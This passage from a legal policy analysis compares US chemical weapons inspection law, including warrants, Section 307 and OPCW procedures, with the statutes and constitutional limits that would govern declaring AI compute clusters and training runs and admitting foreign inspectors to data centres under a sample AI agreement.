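| Who starts it | OPCW | Another member state |
| Who seeks the warrant | Commerce | Justice Department, with Commerce's help |
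| Test | The required facts are in a sworn affidavit | Probable cause |
| Minimum notice to the State Department | 24 to 120 hours | 12 hours before inspectors reach the country |
| Time limit at the site | 96 or 24 hours for most plants | 84 hours |

An administrative warrant is a judge's permission for a regulatory inspection, and the government does not have to suspect anyone of anything to get it. For a routine chemical inspection, the official's affidavit must show that:

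- the convention is in force for the United States
- the site has to report and is subject to routine inspection
- the purpose is one the treaty allows, such as checking a declaration
- the OPCW chose the site under the treaty's procedures, which for Schedule 3 plants means a weighted random draw
- the site has had no more than one routine inspection that year, and a Schedule 3 or other organic chemical inspection would not take the national total above 20

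The affidavit must also identify the areas and documents to search, the earliest and latest times for the inspection, and a duration within the treaty's limits. If it contains all this, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant. Most of the facts come from government files, so an official could prepare much of the affidavit before the company replied. The judge normally hears only the government's side.

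A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant. The government must swear to probable cause and describe exactly what it wants to search and seize. It must also give the judge the requesting state's evidence or reasons, the OPCW's basis for choosing the site, the records and samples the inspectors want, the inspectors' names, and any other evidence that someone has violated or is violating the 1998 Act.

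The suspicion comes from another country, which may be relying on a spy it does not want to expose. American prosecutors would have to turn that country's claim into sworn evidence against an American company, possibly within a day or so, and they might not believe the claim themselves. If the judge refused a warrant, the inspectors would have no right to enter.

The government has some room to negotiate before that happens. Before any inspection, a state that suspects a violation can ask for an explanation, and a company that receives a written request from Commerce must supply the relevant information within five working days, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*. Inspectors arrive with a proposed boundary for the search, and the host team can propose a different one, according to the bureau's *Chemical Weapons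 Convention Bulletin* (2006).

### The Senate's conditions

The Senate set the warrant rules when it approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, by 74 votes to 26 and with 28 conditions. Condition 28 of the U.S. Senate (1997) resolution required the president to certify that, when an owner refused an inspection, the government would get a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection and an administrative warrant for a routine one. Condition 18 required him to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. President Clinton made both certifications the next day in his *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Clinton, 1997), and Congress wrote them into the 1998 Act.

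The warrant condition is easy to defend under the treaty because the convention's rules for challenge inspections require the inspected state to allow the greatest possible access while taking account of its constitutional limits on searches. The negotiators foresaw that a judge might refuse a warrant, though a refusal could still leave the state that requested the inspection unsatisfied.

The sample condition is harder to defend. The convention lets inspectors send samples to approved laboratories in other countries. Approved American laboratories could test the samples instead, but a state that suspected the United States of cheating would then have to accept American results.

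### The president's power to refuse

Section 307 of the 1998 Act goes further than either condition. The president may deny a request for a routine or challenge inspection of any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The section does not require the president to offer inspectors an alternative, consult Congress or convince a judge.

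The Judiciary Committee had added this provision and the ban on exporting samples to the bill, and supporters of the convention objected to both, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). They argued that blocking a challenge inspection would violate a basic premise of the treaty, and that the treaty would be weaker if other countries gave themselves the same power. Defenders said the two provisions protected national security and companies' proprietary information.

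The critics have the better reading of the treaty. It lets a state protect sensitive sites during a challenge inspection through managed access, but only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection altogether. The Council can do so by a three-quarters vote if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. A president could cite Section 307's opening words, "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", as proof of good faith, but another government would have no way to enforce them.

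The provisions are easier to defend on political grounds. The government could not make companies report until the bill became law. Supporters of the convention backed the bill despite their objections and meant to seek changes before enactment, but both provisions stayed in. The presidential veto in section 307 may have reassured members of Congress who worried about foreign inspectors in defence plants, even if no president ever used it. No use of section 307 against an inspection is publicly known.

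### Damage, leaks and refusals

Under the 1998 Act, the United States government is liable if an inspector breaks equipment, ruins a batch of product or steals a process, even when the inspector works for the OPCW. A company can sue the government in federal district court for any tort (a civil wrong such as negligent damage), and the government may not plead sovereign immunity, its usual protection from lawsuits (U.S. Code).

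Claims over stolen secrets go mainly to the Court of Federal Claims, under the same notice and proof rules as other leaks. The court must consider, among other things, whether similar technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. A company can also sue any foreign person or business that unlawfully obtained or used its property.

The government can then try to recover its money. If an inspector acted on his own country's orders and that country refuses to reimburse the United States, the attorney general can sue that country in Washington, D.C. Collecting from an unwilling foreign government would be harder.

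Wilfully refusing entry, or delaying or disrupting an authorised inspection, is illegal. The 1998 text set a civil penalty of up to $25,000, five times the figure for failing to file a report, and inflation adjustments have since raised it. Each day counts as a separate violation. Knowing violations also carry up to a year in prison, and a court can order the company to admit inspectors (U.S. Code). Because a company may also withhold consent without giving a reason, the natural reading is that it can refuse Commerce's notice without penalty, but not a warrant.

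Congress also barred the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right, for any purpose related to the treaty, as a condition of a federal contract or benefit. The government therefore can't make a chemical company accept warrantless inspections in exchange for government business. A similar clause in an AI statute would rule out one of the easier ways to get access to data centres whose owners sell to the government.

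Anyone facing a search can challenge the Act's constitutionality. Congress expected such lawsuits and required courts to put them ahead of almost all other cases until the end of 2000. The regulations came out so late that the first industry inspection did not take place until May of that year, so companies facing inspections had this priority for less than eight months.

### The record since 2000

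The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had hosted 67 inspections by February 2006. It reached 100 in November 2008, "with no reported loss of proprietary or confidential business information", according to its *BIS Hosts Ceremony Marking Completion of 100 Industry Inspections* (2008). Inspections paused during the pandemic. The bureau's *FY 2022 Annual Report* counted ten in fiscal 2022. Commerce's 2025 supporting statement counts 21 in a year, at an average cost of $11,928 to the company and $24,731 to the government. Commerce also estimates that an inspection takes 577 hours of a company's time. At Commerce's rate of $56.52 an hour, that would cost about $32,600, so the estimated hours are probably too high or the reported costs too low.

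None of these official accounts mentions a company refusing entry or a court issuing a warrant, but this is limited evidence that every company consented. The president's annual report to Congress must cover the number of inspections, their cost, any inspectors the United States has barred, possible industrial espionage and any claims of lost trade secrets (U.S. Code). It must also describe inspections that other countries disrupted or delayed, but the Act does not specifically require it to cover refusals at home. Still, if companies had often gone to court, lawyers and trade associations would probably have publicised it. No challenge inspection of an American company is publicly known, so the criminal warrant procedure appears untested.

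Inspections have probably gone smoothly in part because the inspectors ask for little. They check figures that the company has already filed, about chemicals that are mostly ordinary commercial products, and a refusal would delay the inspection only briefly.

### The nuclear comparison

The United States also admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under the Additional Protocol, which supplements its older nuclear inspection arrangements. Congress passed the implementing statute in 2006, and the protocol took effect on 6 January 2009. Inspectors can visit a site to look for undeclared nuclear material or to resolve questions about the US declaration.

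Much as in chemical inspections, Commerce hosts visits to the commercial sites it is responsible for, asks the owner for consent and can seek a warrant if the owner refuses. Its regulations keep employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace safety agencies off the host team (eCFR), so companies need not fear that a treaty visit will also serve as a pollution or safety inspection. AI companies would probably ask for the same protection from consumer and competition regulators.

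The main difference is that the protocol lets the United States exclude activities of direct national security significance, along with associated places and information. Under the Commerce regulations, as reproduced on the private site CustomsMobile, a company's consent does not cover these activities. Officials also apply the exclusion before any inspector arrives, by vetting every declared activity for security concerns and sending the list to Congress for review.

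The IAEA agreed to this exclusion, so the United States can rely on it without breaking the protocol. By contrast, a president who used section 307 to block a chemical inspection would probably break the convention. An AI treaty could copy the nuclear approach, but it would work less well between rivals. The United States is openly a nuclear power, so the IAEA does not need to see its weapons sites. In an AI agreement, one side might exclude as a military secret the cluster that the other side most wanted to see.

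### What a data centre visit would need

Congress could adapt the routine procedure to the sample agreement fairly easily. An affidavit could show that the agreement was in force, that the owner had declared a cluster above the agreed size, and that the visit fell within the annual limit. It would also have to show how the site was chosen. The OPCW is neutral, but the sample agreement has only a joint commission of the two states, so an American judge may be uneasy if a rival government picks the building. Choosing at random from the declared clusters would reduce much of that concern.

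Inspectors could check hardware better than software during the visit. An owner with two days' notice could not easily remove 100,000 chips, and inspectors could count racks, read serial numbers and compare the power supply with the declared computing capacity. A training run can stop in seconds, so inspectors would need logs to check it, just as chemical inspectors rely on production records. The owner would have to keep those logs by law.

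Managed access would also need different rules. Chemical inspectors can do useful work with the computers logged off, but in a data centre the computers are the subject of the inspection. Covering the racks would protect the owner's network design but make it impossible to count the chips. The treaty would have to settle in advance what inspectors could see. A facility agreement for each large site would be worthwhile, though chemical companies have mostly ignored such agreements. It could also keep the site running during inspections. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, stopping 100,000 chips for 96 hours would cost $19.2 million, about 1,600 times what an average chemical inspection costs a company.

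The closest equivalent to a chemical sample would be a saved copy of a model or part of a training run that verifiers could repeat. If Congress followed its 1998 precedent for chemical samples, that material would have to stay in the United States. Verifiers could repeat the work there, but the other state would need its own way to confirm that the computers running the test could be trusted.

An undeclared cluster would be the hardest case. The sample agreement provides for a few visits a year but does not specify whether they can include undeclared sites. If they can, and Congress kept the 1998 rule, the government would need probable cause to believe that someone had broken American law. Satellite images of a large building that uses a lot of power might show that it was a data centre without showing that its owner had a duty to declare it. Unless Congress had made hiding a cluster an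 offence, there would be no crime to justify a criminal warrant.

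## Limits the courts place on compelled reports and inspections

A treaty does not loosen the Constitution's limits on what the government may do at home. The leading case is *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Military courts had convicted two women of murdering their husbands, American servicemen stationed in England and Japan, under executive agreements with those countries that let the military hold the trials. The Supreme Court freed the women because the Constitution entitled them to a jury. Justice Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation could confer power "free from the restraints of the Constitution".

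A statute implementing the sample agreement would therefore have to satisfy the same rules as any domestic regulation. Under those rules, the government can easily demand reports, but entering a building is somewhat harder. Courts have also become less willing to let officials find new powers in old statutes, which is the bigger problem for anyone hoping to rely on the Defense Production Act.

### Demands for reports

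In the 1940s the Federal Trade Commission ordered a group of salt producers to stop fixing prices, and later told them to file detailed reports showing that they had obeyed. Morton Salt refused, arguing among other things that the commission was fishing for evidence. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) the Supreme Court sided with the commission. Justice Jackson compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects the law is being violated "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not."

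Courts still use the test Justice Jackson set out in United States v. Morton Salt Co. (1950). A demand for information is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency does not need a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing.

A demand for the address and capacity of every cluster above a stated size, and for every training run above 10^26 operations, is highly definite. Relevance would be easy to show under a statute whose purpose was to supply treaty declarations. Verification is also meant to provide assurance that a company is obeying the law. Authority is the difficult condition because it depends on what the statute permits. A section 705 survey conducted only to inform a treaty partner could fail that condition without raising any constitutional question.

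The six-monthly schedule should not be a problem either. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that required banks to routinely report large cash transactions to the Treasury. A company also cannot refuse to report on the ground that its answers would incriminate it, because the Court has held since 1906 that corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination.

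Congress would still have to give companies a way to object. Los Angeles used to require hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and made refusal a crime. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck the rule down, 5–4, because hotel owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing punishment for refusing. A subpoena meets this requirement, because the government normally has to ask a court to enforce it. It is less clear that a mandatory survey under section 705 does, since wilful refusal is a crime. The government could answer that companies have weeks to reply and can sue in the meantime, whereas hotels had to show their registers on the spot.

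### Entering a data centre

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that federal workplace safety inspections without a warrant, which Congress had authorised, violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The case arose in 1975, when the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho asked an inspector for a warrant and the inspector had none.

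The warrant the Court required is easy to get. An inspector can show specific evidence of a violation, or just that officials chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The administrative warrants in the 1998 chemical weapons law follow this model. Random selection from the declared clusters would meet the test. If the other state picked the sites itself, it would have to use criteria that a judge could check.

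*Barlow's* also bears on undeclared clusters. The 1998 law requires a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection because the Senate insisted on one, but the Constitution may not require it. Congress could let a judge authorise a visit to an undeclared site on specific evidence that its owner had broken the reporting rule, which courts generally treat as a lower standard than criminal probable cause. But in *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), a case about arson investigators in a burnt house, the Court required a criminal warrant when the main purpose of a search is to find evidence of a crime. If Congress made hiding a cluster a crime, a company could argue that every challenge inspection had that purpose. Officials could defend the visit more easily if it led to a compulsory declaration and a fine rather than a prosecution.

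The government could gather evidence for such a warrant from the air. After Dow Chemical refused to let environmental officials back into its plant in Midland, Michigan, the officials hired a photographer to fly over it. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Court held 5–4 that this was not a search. The majority suggested that using satellite technology unavailable to the public might require a warrant, but anyone can now buy detailed commercial satellite images. It is less clear whether officials could take heat readings without a warrant. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court required police to get a warrant before scanning a house with a thermal imager, but its reasoning rested on the privacy of the home, and a data centre has much less privacy.

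### Whether AI is a "closely regulated" industry

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn automobile junkyard under a New York law that authorized such inspections. The Court reasoned that owners of closely regulated businesses have a reduced expectation of privacy, so the government can inspect without a warrant if it has a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections are necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute limits when, where and how inspectors search.

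In *Patel* the Court said it had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, despite centuries of rules about licences and guests. Frontier AI looks like a weaker candidate than hotels. No American law requires a licence to train a model, and the first state reporting duty, which took effect in January 2026, does not apply to companies that only rent out chips.

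The best argument for treating AI as a closely regulated industry, which officials can inspect without a warrant, comes from *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mine inspections. The Court said that the age of a regulatory scheme could not be the only test, because officials could then never inspect a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. The *Patel* majority also noted that running a hotel poses no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", whereas AI developers have publicly warned that their models could cause catastrophes. These points might persuade a court after Congress had regulated AI for some years, with licences, mandatory logs and regular inspections. A new statute that only declared AI closely regulated would probably fail, because upholding it would let Congress remove the warrant requirement from any industry.

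The exception would not help the government much. Police wanted to surprise Burger because stolen parts move quickly. Officials would usually have time to get a warrant before anyone could move the chips in a large data centre, so surprise would help only in checking what the chips were running.

### Public statements about AI

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply, including strict scrutiny and an intermediate test. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. It requires the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive it. The intermediate test covers commercial speech, such as advertising, and requires the law to directly advance a substantial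 interest without being more extensive than necessary.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission because a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service if the rule reasonably relates to its interest in preventing deception of consumers and is not unduly burdensome.

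*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made that test harder to use. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court ruled against the state, partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies have since argued that many other disclosures are controversial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has rejected required cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagree about the danger.

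The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerns a subject closer to AI. California had ordered social media companies to report twice a year on how they moderated hate speech, misinformation and similar material. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement because, in its view, California was making companies take positions on politically fraught categories that the state had chosen. The court suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its existing policies.

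The first AI case challenges California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their models' training data, covering 12 topics such as sources, size and copyright status. Elon Musk's xAI sued days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. But he declined to apply the *Zauderer* test, which the Supreme Court has applied only to misleading advertising, and used intermediate scrutiny instead. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

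The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. California calls the training-data summaries its law requires "classic commercial speech" in a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state, arguing that courts should relax their review of laws that give the public accurate information about products.

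California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk. This leaves these laws more open than AB 2013 to the objection that the state is forcing a company to give an opinion on a contested question. Facts could answer few such objections, but the state could respond that companies write their own frameworks and choose their own conclusions.

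### Confidential reports to the government

The sample agreement does not require anyone to publish anything. Lawyers can read the cases in two ways on whether that matters.

On the reading that favours the government, a confidential filing is ordinary regulation and barely involves speech. Companies file tax returns and accident reports every year without a constitutional dispute. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court barred North Carolina from making professional fundraisers recite their fees to donors, but said the state could publish the financial forms it required them to file. Judge Bernal drew a similar line in the xAI case, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He treated AB 2013 as a duty to address the public directly rather than to report to the government, and it was the duty to address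 the public that called for strict scrutiny, unless the speech was commercial.

The companies' reading relies on cases in which courts ruled against reporting requirements even though the reports were confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that charities file confidential lists of their major donors with the state. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that online businesses assess, in confidential reports, the risk that children would see harmful content. A company could also argue that treaty reports cannot qualify as commercial speech, because no customer will ever see them, and that strict scrutiny therefore applies.

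The government has the better case on the sample agreement's facts. The donor lists threatened people's freedom to join a cause anonymously, and the Ninth Circuit said the child safety reports made businesses "opine". The number of chips in a building is not an opinion and reveals nobody's associations. Even under strict scrutiny, checking a rival's compliance with an arms control agreement would be a strong national security interest, and requiring a short list of figures would be a narrow way to pursue that interest. The government would have a harder case if a treaty asked developers to judge how dangerous their models were.

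### Trade secrets and a rival state

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and trade secrets can be property. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health and safety studies that it had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency to sell its pesticides. Congress later let the agency disclose much of the data and use it when judging competitors' applications. The Court held that whether this was a taking depended on the protection the law gave each study when Monsanto filed it.

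| When Monsanto filed | What the law said at the time | Could disclosure be a taking? | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No | A voluntary report with no terms attached |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The agency would keep trade secrets confidential | Yes | A survey answer under section 705(d) |
| From October 1978 | The agency could use and disclose the data | No | A report under a new statute that provides for transfer |

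If the president sent companies' section 705 answers to a joint commission, the companies would have a serious claim, because they supplied the data under a promise of confidentiality. The government would reply that the promise was never absolute. Section 705(d) has always let the president disclose information when secrecy harms the national defense, so companies knew the risk when they filed.

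A new statute that announced the transfer in advance would put companies in Monsanto's position after 1978. But the Court called that a voluntary exchange, in which Monsanto gave up secrecy and received permission to sell pesticides. An AI developer would get nothing in return for its report and could not decline to file it. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers, the Court said that selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property. A federal appeals court ruled in 2002 that Massachusetts could not make cigarette companies hand over ingredient lists that officials might then publish. So advance notice alone might not defeat a claim by a developer with a real secret.

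It is unclear whether cluster sizes and operation counts are trade secrets. xAI argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Judge Bernal was willing to accept that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too vaguely to show that they were. A cluster's size is not secret if satellite images already show it. The number of operations used to train an unreleased model is a better candidate, since a competitor could use it to estimate the model's scale. Trade secret claims would be strongest under a treaty that covers training code and data, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does.

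The Court said in *Monsanto* that the value of a trade secret lies in the owner's power to exclude others, so giving a secret to even one foreign government could harm the developer without the secret ever being published. If the treaty partner funds its own AI companies, it is close to being the competitor that the developer most wants to exclude.

The takings clause would not normally stop the government from sending a company's secrets abroad. The company's usual remedy would be to sue for money afterwards in the Court of Federal Claims, much as the 1998 chemical weapons law provides. The Trade Secrets Act could block the transfer itself, because it makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets unless the law authorises it. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a regulation counts as authorisation only if it rests on power that Congress granted.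 An official who sent company secrets abroad under an executive agreement alone would therefore risk prosecution.

### Whether Congress has the power

Congress can pass only laws the Constitution authorizes, and a treaty can widen that power. In 1913 Congress passed a law protecting migratory birds, and two federal judges held that the subject belonged to the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain covering birds that crossed the Canadian border, and Congress passed a new statute to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing the statute. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), Justice Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that if the treaty was valid, so was the statute that implemented it.

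*Bond v. United States* (2014) tested that rule under the chemical weapons law. Carol Anne Bond learned that her husband had fathered a friend's child, and she spread irritant chemicals on the friend's car, mailbox and front door. The friend burned her thumb, and federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. All nine justices sided with Bond. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six, held that a court should not read the statute to cover a local assault unless Congress had clearly said so. The other three would have ruled for her on constitutional grounds. Justices Scalia and Thomas rejected the idea that a treaty can expand Congress's powers, and Justice Alito thought the treaty power did not extend to such a matter.

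*Holland* therefore remains law, though it has critics on the Court. An AI statute would hardly need it, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce, and training a model on thousands of purchased chips to sell access to it is plainly commercial. The treaty power would matter more if the statute covered small numbers of chips. If Congress adopted the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100 chips, the law might reach a university department or a hobbyist with no customers, and *Bond* suggests that Congress should name such owners expressly.

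### Why an old statute is a weaker basis than a new one

Since 2022 the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let presidents and agencies draw large new powers from generally worded statutes, most recently in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports. The Court held, six to three, that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

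The six justices disagreed about why. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. They demanded clear authorisation from Congress, noting that no president had used the Act for tariffs in half a century and that the government itself claimed the policy was worth trillions of dollars. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

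No president is known to have used section 705 to collect data for a foreign government, so a demand for treaty reports would lack a known precedent, as the tariffs did. But it would be far smaller in scale, requiring a few companies to fill in forms, while the student loan plan that the Court struck down in 2023 would have cost $430 billion. The major questions doctrine would be a more serious threat if a president used section 705 to send foreign inspectors into data centres.

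The government might also argue that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs. Roberts rejected that argument for tariffs because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime, but he did not decide whether it would succeed for other foreign affairs powers. The government could say that arms control, unlike tariffs, is a presidential power because presidents negotiate agreements. A developer could say that ordering a private company to file reports is lawmaking, whatever the reason for the order. The three dissenters, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, favoured an exception for foreign affairs, but no majority has decided the question.

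The 1977 Act has its own reporting power, which Biden meant to use for his rules on cloud companies' foreign customers. That power covers only transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so it would not reach an American company's cluster that served only Americans. The president would also have to rely on an emergency over a foreign threat to keep a promise to a foreign state, which would be awkward to defend in court.

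*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects smaller disputes about a statute's wording. It ended the courts' 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The case was about inspection. Congress had let regulators put observers on fishing boats, and the regulators decided that herring crews should pay the observers' wages, though the statute did not specify who should pay. An AI law that let inspectors in without saying who pays for them, or what counts as a single training run, would invite the same kind of lawsuit.

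Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give officials discretion. Section 705 does so by letting the president decide what information is "necessary or appropriate". But a judge would still decide whether the Act's purposes include informing a foreign government. In November 2023, when agencies could still hope for deference on such questions, Morrison Foerster left open whether the Act supported even Biden's domestic reporting requirement.

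A new statute would avoid most of these arguments. If Congress required owners of clusters above a given size to report them every six months, and required the Commerce Department to send the reports to the joint commission, a company could not argue that officials had claimed a power Congress never gave them. It could still bring the constitutional claims about speech, searches and property, but those are its weaker claims against a short factual report. The statute would probably also stay in force during the lawsuit, so the government would keep receiving reports. In xAI's case, developers have had to publish their summaries throughout the company's eleven months in court.

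## Testing each law against one sample agreement

The sample agreement requires the United States to list its large computing clusters, declare every training run above 10^26 operations and admit a few foreign inspectors a year. No US law in force does all of this for AI. The table answers the five questions from the first section for each law. Two Biden-era measures are not binding now, but the table includes them because their disclosure terms for companies were close to what the agreement needs. The last row shows how the 1998 chemical weapons law would work if Congress copied it for AI.

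| Law | Whom does it reach? | Cluster list | Training runs | Foreign site visits | May the commission see the data? | What happens on refusal? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 | Any person or company with a US presence | Yes, as an industry study | Arguably | No, US officials only | Only if the president finds that secrecy harms defence | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison; court order | Until 11 December 2026, unless renewed |
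| 2023 executive order | Developers and owners of large clusters | Yes | Yes | No | As section 705 | As section 705 | Ended January 2025 |
| 2024 proposed rule | US persons above its thresholds | Not locations | Yes | No | As section 705 | As section 705 | Never took effect |
| 2026 voluntary framework and accord | Companies that join | No | No | No | If the company consents | No legal penalty | Until either side leaves |
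| Export Control Reform Act | Anyone subject to export controls | Only with an export link | Only with an export link | No, US officials only | Possibly, if it stays private | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison | No expiry, but Commerce can drop a control |
| California and New York laws | Developers that train above 10^26 | No | That a model exists, not its size | No | Not from the states | Up to $1 million; $3 million for repeats in New York | Until repeal or preemption |
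| Chemical weapons law, copied for AI | Whoever Congress names | Yes | Yes | Yes, with consent or a warrant | Yes, automatically | Fines, up to a year in prison; court order | Until repeal |

### The answers that decide the result

Section 705 reaches more companies than any other existing law, including the cloud companies that the voluntary framework and the state laws miss. A declaration that left out Microsoft's and Amazon's clusters might do more harm than no declaration. The other state's satellites would show large data centres missing from the American list, and its analysts could not tell whether American law had failed to cover them or the United States had deliberately hidden them.

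Most of the laws fail the agreement's transfer requirement. Officials could not solve this by collecting figures under section 705 and sending them under the looser export rule, because section 705(d) protects anything the government obtains under section 705. Requesting the figures again under the export statute would work only for clusters with some link to exports.

Only the chemical model lets foreign inspectors enter a building over its owner's objection. Under section 705, an American official could inspect the site and describe it to the commission. But the commission would then be relying on an account from the government it was supposed to check. The official's notes would also fall under the same confidentiality rule as a survey answer.

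The size of a penalty matters less than whether the company clearly has a duty to disclose. Export violations can bring 20 years in prison, but that is little threat to a developer that exports nothing. New York's maximum penalty is $3 million, compared with $10,000 under section 705, but it applies to failure to file reports that contain neither chip counts nor operations. A reluctant developer would worry most about a court order backed by contempt fines, which is possible under both section 705 and the chemical law.

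Section 705 could stop supplying data if Congress let it expire or a president stopped using it. A ten-year agreement would need 20 declarations, and each would require that the section still be in force and that the president use it. A law modeled on the 1998 law would stay in force unless Congress repealed it, though a president could still neglect to enforce it.

### A training run under section 705 alone

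Suppose the agreement takes effect on 1 January 2028, and each declaration is due 90 days after the end of the half-year it covers. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same interval for annual declarations. An American developer rents 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips from a cloud company in Texas and starts training a model on 1 March.

At 40% of their theoretical speed, the chips perform about 2.4 × 10^19 operations a second. The developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which would take 58 days. In April it decides to extend the run to 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and the run ends on 13 May. The American declaration is due on 28 September.

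Assume that Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act and left section 705 unchanged. The government would have to go through these steps:

1. In May a Commerce official defines the survey's scope and purpose, as section 705 requires. If the official wrote that a treaty required the data, the survey would fall outside the Act. The stated purpose therefore has to be a study of whether American industry has enough computing capacity for defence.
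2. In early July Commerce sends the survey to the developer and the cloud company. It has to know about both already, because no rule requires them to come forward.
3. By mid-August both companies answer and ask for confidential treatment.
4. In September the State Department needs the figures for the declaration. The president has to find that withholding them is contrary to the interest of the national defense.
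5. By 28 September the declaration either goes to the commission or stays in Washington.

If both companies cooperate, the process fails at step 4. Commerce has the right figures but cannot send them without a kind of finding the Act was not written to support. The president could sign one, arguing that the other state will declare its runs only in exchange. But the second declaration, covering July to December 2028, is due on 31 March 2029, ten weeks after the next president takes office. A new president could block it by refusing to sign, without changing any law.

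If the developer objects, the process can fail at step 2. Its lawyers would argue that the capacity study is a pretext and cite the agreement's reporting schedule as evidence. xAI's challenge to California's training-data law has lasted eleven months, and a case that long would span at least one more declaration date. The government would probably have to file its declaration without the developer's figures or wait.

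A third problem arises if the commission doubts the data it receives and wants to inspect the Texas site. The owner can refuse, and no US law authorizes a judge to let the foreign inspectors in.

### The same run under a chemical-style statute

Suppose Congress passes a statute in 2027 modeled on the 1998 law. It covers anyone in the United States who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations or owns a cluster above the agreed size, and the Commerce Department has its final rule ready before the agreement takes effect.

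1. By 3 September 2027 the developer forecasts a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations.
2. By 13 April 2028 it tells Commerce that it will continue to 1.5 × 10^26. That is 25% above the forecast, and the chemical rules require 15 days' notice of an increase of 20% or more.
3. By 29 August the developer declares the run, with its operations, dates and location. The cloud company separately declares the cluster's address and its number and type of chips.
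4. Commerce checks the two filings against each other and passes them to the State Department.
5. By 28 September the State Department sends them to the commission. Nobody has to sign a finding, and the companies cannot block the transfer.

The commission can then calculate that 60,000 H100s, running at the same 40% of theoretical speed, could have performed about 3.7 × 10^26 operations between January and June. The declared run accounts for 40% of that total, and the other 2.2 × 10^26 would have been enough for another run above the threshold. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as customers using the chips to run finished models. But the commission can now ask what the remaining capacity was used for, which it could not have done if only the developer had reported.

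Commerce could use one of its visits to get an answer. The inspectors could count the chips and compare the usage logs with the declared dates. If the cloud company refused entry, Commerce would take an affidavit to a judge, with most of the facts drawn from the company's own filing.

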